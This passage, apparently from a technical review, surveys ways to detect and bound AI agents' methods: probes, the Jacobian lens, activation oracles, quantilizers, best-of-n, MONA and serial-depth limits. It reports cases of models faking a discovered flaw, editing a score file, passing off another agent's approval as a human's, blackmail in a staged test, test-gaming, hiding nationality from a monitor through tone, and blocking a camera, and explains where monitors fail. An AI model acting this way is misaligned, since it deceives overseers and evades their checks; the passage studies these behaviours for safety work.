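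*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that the average AUC of deception probes across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar subjects after reinforcement learning, although the training had never rewarded the models for evading a probe. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the activations still carried information, since reversing the scores would give 0.624, even though the drop could suggest that the models had learned to hide what they knew.

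A probe's output can end up reversed even if the model isn't hiding anything from the probe. If the model tells the truth in every training example, "this statement is true" and "this is the model's answer" have the same labels, and the probe can learn either. If it learns the second, it will label statements incorrectly when the model lies, marking the lie as true and the correct answer as false. An operator can't simply reverse the probe, because that requires knowing when the model is lying.

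Recent results on detecting sabotage are more encouraging. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes did better than every text monitor that read only the agent's actions, and used far less compute. They didn't need the chain of thought, and they worked better on more capable models. But such a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs. If an agent considers deleting a failing test a legitimate repair, its activations may contain nothing for a sabotage probe to detect.

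### Probes on Gemini's traffic

Google has used probes in its public Gemini service. These probes detect what users are asking for, not the model's planned method, but they have had to handle more varied inputs than most laboratory probes.

Linear probes did worst on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues tested one on short attack requests, it missed 14 percent of them. When they placed attack requests among whole code repositories, it missed 99 percent. This happens because the formula above averages over all tokens. If 100 tokens of an attack each contribute +5 and 99,900 harmless tokens each contribute −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

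Their preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks, even though the team trained it only on short ones. It also missed 9 percent of short attacks, 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42 percent of those that another model disguised as part of a story. It raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of ordinary short coding prompts and 1.2 percent of long ones.

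Like other inputs that are hard for probes, a coding agent's record is long, mostly harmless, and develops over many steps. A probe that works on single answers may therefore miss the few lines where the agent decides to tamper with the tests.

### Ninety-five true alarms in ten thousand

As with METR's detector of clue use, most of a probe's alarms will be false if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a probe detects 95 percent of bad responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. A million responses contain 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones, so the operator gets

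0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Detecting all 100 bad responses instead of 95 would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct.

Checking an agent repeatedly makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a probe checks each of 500 commands in a run and has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise at least one in more than 99 percent of honest runs. *Telling FIBS* also names false positives as a possible obstacle to using sabotage probes in practice.

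The usual remedy is a second check that takes more compute. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. They accepted the probe's classification when the score was very low or very high, and sent the cases in between to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone and used the language model in about 8 percent of cases, though the margins of error were wide.

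In the example above, the operator could send all 10,094 alarms to a reviewer with the same error rates as the probe. If the two made independent mistakes, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read. But the reviewer may repeat some of the probe's mistakes, for example by also mistaking a legitimate security exercise for an attack. The reviewer also can't catch the five bad responses that the probe missed, because only alarms are sent for review.

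### When information is present but unused

A probe might find that a coding agent's activations register a test file, but as with any pattern in the activations, this doesn't prove that the agent uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe a check called amnesic probing, which removes the part of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − ((h·w)/‖w‖²) w.

The probe then gives every input the same score. If the agent stops editing tests, the information probably contributed to the edits. If the agent keeps editing them, it may not have used the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. Removing the information can also disturb neighbouring concepts, which would make a change in behaviour hard to interpret.

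Researchers also need to check that a probe hasn't merely memorised its examples, which they can do by training the same kind of probe on random labels. An accuracy of 90 percent on the real labels means little if the probe trained on random labels reaches 85 percent.

A forecaster can use a signal that reliably appears before the method, even without proof that the model uses it. In the parentheses experiment, patterns that a model did not use still predicted which rule it would apply. But if nothing in the network connects the signal to the behaviour, the signal may stop predicting it when the tasks change. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early detection and for deciding what to examine further, but not for judging whether a model is safe.

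### The Jacobian lens

Someone has to choose what a probe looks for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, that requires neither this choice nor labelled examples. It converts activations into a ranked list of the words they make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Researchers at Anthropic developed it, and most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

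The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ for the token at position t. The Jacobian records how much each number in the final layer would change, at that position or a later one, if each number in h(ℓ, t) changed slightly. The researchers calculate this for 1,000 prompts and take the average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t.

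On any one prompt, the rates of change depend on what the model happens to be doing with a concept. Averaging leaves the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word. To read a new activation h, the researchers compute

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ)h)),

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers calculate J(ℓ) once for each layer, so later readings are cheap.

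Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activation patterns that can be made by adding together a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. J-lens readings are most informative in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and readings from later layers mostly show the next token.

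### Changing what the model silently works out

The lens often reveals intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the list first, then "42" in later layers, then "49". To test whether the model uses such steps, Gurnee and colleagues swap one J-lens vector for another and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

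In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", and the model answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, it answered 6. The lens also showed a planned rhyme, as the attribution graphs had for Haiku. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of the line from "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

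Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for another in the model's activations produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap took effect at earlier layers than a direct edit to the answer, which is evidence that it changed a step in the reasoning and did not just insert a new answer.

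In another experiment, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part worked in 28 percent. That fell to 6 percent when the researchers also held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of the outside part's influence had passed through the J-space.

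### What the model does without its J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. Under the heaviest suppression, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also became worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

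The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have done silently. This fits the argument from necessity. An agent that works out a complicated new way to defeat a scoring program may have to write down the steps or hold them in the J-space, and an operator who reads both has a better chance of seeing them.

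Practised skills are harder to see with the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing number representations in the J-space had no effect on the line breaks. Numbers appeared only when someone asked the model for the line's length or for something that depended on it.

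### What the lens leaves unseen

Training may have rewarded a coding agent thousands of times for special-casing tests. By the time an operator uses the agent, the habit could be as automatic as breaking a line of text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space in this way, and do not claim that monitoring it is sufficient. They also have no rule for predicting which tasks will use the J-space.

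The lens also gives separate words without the relations between them. A list containing "edit", "test" and "forbidden" could come from an agent about to break a rule or from one following it. Mentioning a concept can also put it on the list. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they never mentioned it. An instruction not to edit the tests might therefore make "edit" more likely to appear.

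Barez and colleagues find the lens useful for studying multi-step reasoning and planning, but note that it reads single tokens, while many concepts take several. If "photo" appears, it could be the start of "photoperiodism" or of something else. An unfamiliar method may have no short name. Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some readings and do not know whether these are noise or concepts they fail to recognise.

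The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, which, according to one theory of the human brain, makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, links to invited commentaries by specialists in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. Anthropic says the findings don't establish whether Claude is conscious. An operator can use the lens without settling that question, because its value for forecasting depends on how often the words it shows precede the actions they seem to describe.

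### Translating activations into sentences

Other tools use a language model trained to describe activations in sentences, which can express the relations that a list of words leaves out. In LatentQA, researchers give a target model an instruction, such as to reply with triumphant pride, and record its activations. They then train a second model to answer questions about the instruction using only the activations. The second model can then answer questions such as "What is the model's goal?" about activations from new prompts.

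In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to about a million examples. These included questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after it. The researchers then used the resulting models, called activation oracles, to examine models that other training had changed in ways the oracles had never encountered.

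One benchmark used 20 models, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that used activations. On a task about instructions hidden in a code, the scores were 59 and 52 percent, respectively. In one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the best method was to have the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is", which needed no activations.

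The oracles could also help identify what a model had learned from bad advice, such as risky financial tips. The researchers gave an oracle the difference between the model's activations before and after training on the tips, and it could name the subject even when the prompt had nothing to do with finance. It did about as well as earlier tools that needed adjusting for each task. This is closer to predicting a kind of method, because an operator could learn what to expect before asking the model about money. But the researchers knew what sort of secret each model had when they wrote the questions.

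An oracle also doesn't indicate how sure it is of its answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate that confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each combination of estimation method and oracle. When an auditor could list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one worked best. An operator with a table of methods the model might use could do the same, but a method missing from the table would get no score.

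### Fluent translations that are wrong

A natural language autoencoder dispenses with questions. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation h in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is ĥ, the verbaliser's reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²,

so a description earns more when it helps the second model get closer to the original.

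*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these systems that Anthropic had released. A judge who saw only the description answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. But the text either did not support or directly contradicted 76 to 93 percent of the descriptions' claims.

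Both results are possible because a description can be broadly right but wrong in its details. One source text contained a singer's stage name followed by his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Likewise, an operator who read that an agent was about to delete a certain test file might be able to conclude only that the agent was thinking about tests.

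When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the descriptions became more informative but less accurate. The reward depends on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description, and a false claim can help with that. Some true claims also get no reward. For example, if a description narrows the activation to one of two opposite directions, the second model's best single guess is their average, which is zero and no better than its guess without the description. The team's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

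The judge compared each claim with the source text, so it would also have marked true claims about unwritten plans as unsupported. The error rate for claims about such plans could be lower than these figures. But an operator, like the judge, cannot tell from the text whether a claim describes a hidden plan or is an invention.

Some correct translations of activations may reflect little of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that existing translators often reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then infer an explanation from it. An operator already has the prompt and could use any capable model to make the same inference. In one of Lek and colleagues' tests, a judge that saw the description but not the prompt predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. It scored 65 to 84 percent on a measure that balances the three outcomes. The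 descriptions therefore had predictive value, but to justify using the tool, an operator would need evidence that adding the description improves forecasts made from the prompt.

### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a concealed aim and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with the reward-seeking model whose computation Lindsey and colleagues later traced. The model had learned to exploit grader biases, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

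The result suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show how much reading activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Most operators of a commercial model lack this access, as the fourth team did. The three successful teams discovered the aim of a finished model. Knowing that aim could help predict the model's later behaviour, but the game did not score teams on such predictions.

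Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the same model. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all kinds of prompt, including a request for a banana bread recipe and a multiplication problem. Neither word ever appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden aim. Because the words appeared before the model wrote its response, an operator could have used them to forecast that it would try to please a grader, but not that it would add chocolate. The researchers knew which words to count, whereas an auditor would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat".

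A similar test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began to respond, even when there was no test to cheat. It showed almost none in a comparison model. The words were already present after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating, and later safety training only partly removed them. So the lens detected a lasting disposition, perhaps early enough to act on, but the words did not distinguish prompts on which the model could cheat from those on which it couldn't.

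### Internal signals during unsanctioned actions

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026 provided cases that nobody had planted. In one, the model failed to find a flaw in an operating system's kernel, so it inserted a fake one to present as its discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file that held the score instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In a third, the model had a second agent approve its action and treated this as a human's approval, while the lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

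Here the researchers used the lens to explain methods after the event. They chose transcripts in which they already knew the model had misbehaved, then looked for words at the important moments. To use "fake" as a warning, an operator would also need to know how often the word appears in honest runs, for instance when an agent creates fake customer records to test a database.

A fourth case shows that an early signal can have an innocent explanation. The model replaced a tool's incorrect output with the right value and did not mention the change. "Hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything, but the researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

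In their clearest test of prediction, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens readout of its activations showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". A forecaster would have had good reason to expect blackmail, but the model didn't attempt it in any of 180 runs.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the model described the scenario as a test in its reasoning in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent. This gives operators reason to distrust the original clean record. However, the 7 percent rate does not predict how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use, because the intervention may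 have changed more than the model's suspicion.

Late signals can still be useful, because the program around an agent executes a command only after the model has finished writing it. If "fake" appears while the model is writing an edit, the program can hold the command until someone reviews it. The signal then needs to arrive only a few seconds before the action, which is much easier to achieve than predicting the method before the run.

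## Bounding methods that cannot be predicted

A bound has to cover every method an agent might choose, including ones nobody has thought of, so it needs a basis other than a forecast. That basis can be the permission system, how the operator selects among proposed actions, what training rewards, the network's design, or a proof about the network's weights.

### Permissions and resources

The simplest way to bound an agent's methods is to take away something a method needs. If nobody can delete the customer database without a certain password, and the agent can't get the password, the agent can't delete the database, however capable it is. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's goal, reasoning or weights.

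To check the argument, the operator needs a description of the environment. The operator lists what the agent can read, write and run at launch, then adds whatever the agent could gain by using those permissions, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If deleting the database never appears, the bound holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, calls for a conservative overestimate of relevant effects where feasible. Overestimating may restrict the agent more than necessary, but leaving out a possible effect can make the whole argument false.

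Suppose the operator makes the tests read-only, but the program that runs them takes its settings from a file in the project folder, which the agent must be able to edit. The agent can change the settings so that the failing tests never run. The permission system has worked correctly, but the operator's description of what to protect left out the settings file. OpenAI's test environment had a similar gap in July 2026, when agents used a store of software packages as a message board.

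Limits on resources work the same way. An agent limited to 200 commands can't itself carry out a method that takes 300, but it might start a program that keeps working after the 200th. A $50 spending limit on each agent still lets 1,000 cooperating agents spend $50,000.

Most permissions that allow harmful methods also allow good ones. An agent without a network connection can't attack strangers, but it also can't install the software it needs. Sometimes the harmful action and the useful one require the same permission. An agent that removes duplicate customer records must be able to delete records, and it is hard to restrict that permission to duplicates. In such cases the operator needs a limit on how often the agent chooses the harmful action.

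### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a limit, called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a source of actions that the operator already trusts, such as the actions a person would take and how often they would take each one. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 percent.

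Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q leaves a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to divide the remaining probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Therefore no action can become more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and c(a) is never negative, then the quantilizer's expected harm is

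Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = (expected harm under the base distribution)/q.

The bound holds however the quantilizer ranks actions, even if its measure of success is badly wrong and puts every harmful action at the top. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm, an action chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such harm is at most the sum of the separate chances, 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10 percent.

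That sum assumes that the base risk is one in a million at every decision, whatever the agent has already done. Suppose a harmful method takes three steps, and the trusted source takes each one with probability 1/100 once it has taken those before, so that it completes the method once in a million attempts. If each step ranks in the top 1 percent, the quantilizer always takes all three. By the last step the base risk has risen to 1/100, and multiplying it by 100 gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out.

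MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, extends the idea to repeated decisions by assuming a form of independence between costs. Another remedy is to apply the quantilizer once, to whole plans. If a plan of 1,000 decisions has a base risk of one in 1,000, the limit is again 10 percent, and it now covers harm that builds up over several steps. But choosing from the best 1 percent of whole plans is a much weaker selection than choosing from the best 1 percent at every step.

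The bound also limits rare successes. If the trusted source fixes a difficult bug in one attempt in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will fix it at most 10 percent of the time. The bound gives no protection when the base rate of harm is q or higher. If human developers improperly edit a test in 1 percent of tasks, the limit for this quantilizer is 100 percent.

No other way of choosing actions gives a better guarantee against unknown harms than quantilization does for the same amount of selection. The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* explains why. A strategy that makes one action far more likely than it was in the base distribution does very badly if all the hidden harm lies in that action. Strategies that score each action on both usefulness and familiarity, then always take the top one, have this problem.

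According to the essay, the quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the harms being one-sided. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, the base distribution's average may look harmless only because the two cancel out, and the quantilizer might select the bad ones. In that case only plain imitation (q = 1) keeps a guarantee. If the possible harm is small and limited, the operator may do better by taking the best action.

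*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that an operator can lower q to get better results, and that performance will seem to improve while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. In reply to a related worry, MIRI says the agent will avoid handing its decisions to an unrestricted optimiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. That helps only if handing over work is rare in the base distribution, and it isn't rare for software developers, who write programs to do things for them.

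### Taking the best of n attempts

Best-of-n sampling gives a matching bound and is easy to carry out. The operator draws n proposals from a base model, scores them and uses the one with the highest score. The result can be harmful only if at least one of the n proposals was. If each is harmful with probability p, then

P(chosen proposal is harmful) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

If p is one in a million, taking the best of n = 100 gives a limit of one in 10,000, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

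Researchers more often describe the change from the base model by its KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, averaged over the outputs of the new system. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the limit

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 3.6 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact values and finds only a small gap when n is much smaller than the number of possible outputs.

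A limit on KL divergence alone would protect the operator far less. If the base model does something with probability p and the new system does it with probability P, the divergence must be at least

P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million, this reaches 3.6 only when P is about 0.31. So a system with the same KL divergence as best-of-100 could do the harmful thing 31 percent of the time. The much stronger limit of one in 10,000 comes from the largest ratio between new and old probabilities, which can't exceed n for best-of-n.

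Choosing the best of n attempts requires running all n to completion. The operator of a coding agent would have to run each one in a contained copy of the project, because discarding an attempt doesn't undo what it did. AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168 a run, and at that rate the best of 100 would cost $16,800.

### Whether a trusted base distribution exists

Both bounds multiply a base rate of harm, so using them requires knowing that rate. By the rule of three, showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million samples, all of them harmless. People can't supply that many proposals, so in practice the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people.

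Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator is a poor substitute for the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it once in 1,000 cases, and a new system behaves exactly like the imitator. The new system's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Training makes the imitator give a high probability to what people do, but does much less to reduce the small probabilities it gives to things people never do.

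The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have until some event E, and then do whatever scores highest. If E has never happened, the data can't be evidence against this explanation. If stating the exception takes 20 bits, it keeps at least 1/2²⁰ (about one millionth) of the weight of the same explanation without the exception. A system allowed to differ from the imitator by slightly more than 20 bits of KL divergence can therefore wait for E and then pursue its score without restraint.

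More training data hardly helps, because the argument applies to any event that is new and simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extremely slowly, and compare them to the unprecedented road conditions that self-driving cars keep meeting. A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem than a system with a KL limit, since multiplying a probability of one in a million by 100 still gives only one in 10,000. But nobody can calculate the corresponding probability for a real model, and it would be higher for a simpler event.

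The proof concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. As a partial check, the team used reinforcement learning on Mixtral, an open language model, with a KL penalty for departing from the original. The original still gave simple behaviours some probability, so the trained version could adopt them with little penalty. It did, and the team calls the result bad but not catastrophic. The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what the person would do. The theory supports this remedy, but the exact version so far requires too much computation to run.

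### Rewarding only steps that a supervisor can judge in advance

Developers can also change what an agent learns to seek. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, aim to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward r₁ and for all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

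where γ sets the weight of later rewards. A large reward at the end therefore reinforces the early steps that made it possible, even if no supervisor understands why they helped. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps only the first reward and adds the supervisor's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

r₁ + approval.

The supervisor approves each step without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that looked sensible to the supervisor.

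Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives an agent no incentive, when it takes a step, to influence any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to win approval by making the current step look better than it is. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates. A network may have learned to reward hack elsewhere, so MONA doesn't strictly bound what the trained agent does.

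In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same rewards, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. At the outset, the team had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

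In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When the researchers changed one applicant from Welsh to English, the model's summary of the same finances became more negative. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

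The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

MONA fails if the approval depends on results. When the researchers determined approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the loan decision, the model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs, so a coding agent trained with MONA might do the same.

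A system trained with MONA misses good plans that its supervisors don't understand. Few human supervisors, for example, would have approved AlphaGo's 37th move in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those. They present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

### Opaque serial depth

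A network's design sets another kind of limit on its methods. According to the argument from necessity, a transformer must use its chain of thought for any long enough calculation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They use opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can perform between one readable piece of text and the next.

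An operation here is a simple step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count once toward the depth. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because the network can add two pairs in parallel and then add the totals. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

A network with one input, two layers of four neurons, and one output has a total depth of 9. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (depth 1), adds the results (depth 2) and applies the function (depth 1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies its four inputs by weights and adds the results, for a depth of 3.

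For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the same counting gives an upper limit of

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, because the model compares all the earlier tokens side by side.

If some way of defeating a scoring program needed 50,000 dependent operations, this model could not work it out without writing something down. But nobody knows how many operations such a method needs. The limit also restricts only how many operations the model can do in sequence. It can still do an enormous number in parallel, and a method it has learned as a habit may need very few in sequence.

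Other designs weaken the limit or remove it. In a recurrent network, which passes activations from each token to the next, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing tokens, and nobody can read those activations, each step adds the depth of the whole network. For Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 steps would raise the limit to nearly 12 million. If a model has a permanent memory of unreadable activations, the network's size and the length of the text no longer bound the depth. A looped transformer, the design that Fortune reports for GPT-6 Astra, would also add depth with each repetition.

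The result also depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that produces text through a series of passes over many tokens at once. The model's limit is 608,016 if people can't interpret what goes from one pass to the next, and 23,571 if they can. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the limit of the comparable Gemma 4 model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no formal definition settles what counts as readable. Even ordinary English may not be fully readable in this sense, since the loan summaries conveyed nationality through their tone.

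### What models do without writing

Depth gives only an upper limit, so researchers also measure what models achieve when they have to answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Without written working, but after seeing ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers correctly about 91 percent of the time. It scored almost zero on problems with five to seven nested operations. This is roughly what we would expect from a limit on consecutive steps, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

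The team also placed filler before the answer, such as a list of animals that was the same for every question. This made many of the models more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. Filler gives a transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel, but adds almost nothing to its serial depth. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also make its answers satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. Reading the list of animals would have revealed nothing about that condition.

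Filler may help for reasons other than the extra computation. In one multiplication test on another model, filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from receiving any information about the question, so the model could not have been using the filler to work on the problem. Some filler also made models abandon the required format. The tasks were artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would let a model hide real misbehaviour from a monitor. But the results show that a low serial depth still allows some purposeful computation that doesn't appear in the text.

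### Proofs about very small transformers

A mathematical proof could bound what a trained network does on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 one-layer transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs also proves exactly how accurate it is, but this is infeasible for a large model.

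To shorten the proof, the researchers used an explanation of how the models work. Each model attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. The proof checks the attention and the copying separately. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value, so the accuracy it guarantees is never higher than the true accuracy.

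| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each part of the model separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The models were equally accurate throughout, and only the guarantee became weaker. The guarantee fell to 0.0003 percent in one of the short proofs that handled the unexplained parts crudely.

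Gross and colleagues identify these unexplained parts as the main obstacle to larger proofs. Suppose ten components each contribute an error of up to 0.1. In practice the errors partly cancel, and if they are independent, their total is typically about 0.3 or less. But a proof that can't show they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. With more components, the worst-case total soon becomes too large to be useful, even if the model works well.

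*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two further papers that used compact proofs. It treats these proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. This is useful, but it falls far short of a guarantee about a coding agent.

A guarantee of average accuracy wouldn't be enough for most operators, because a proof of 95 percent accuracy puts no limit on behaviour in the other 5 percent of cases. Someone would have to define a method formally before they could exclude it, and "deletes records that the customer still needs" is much harder to define than "names the largest number".

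### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

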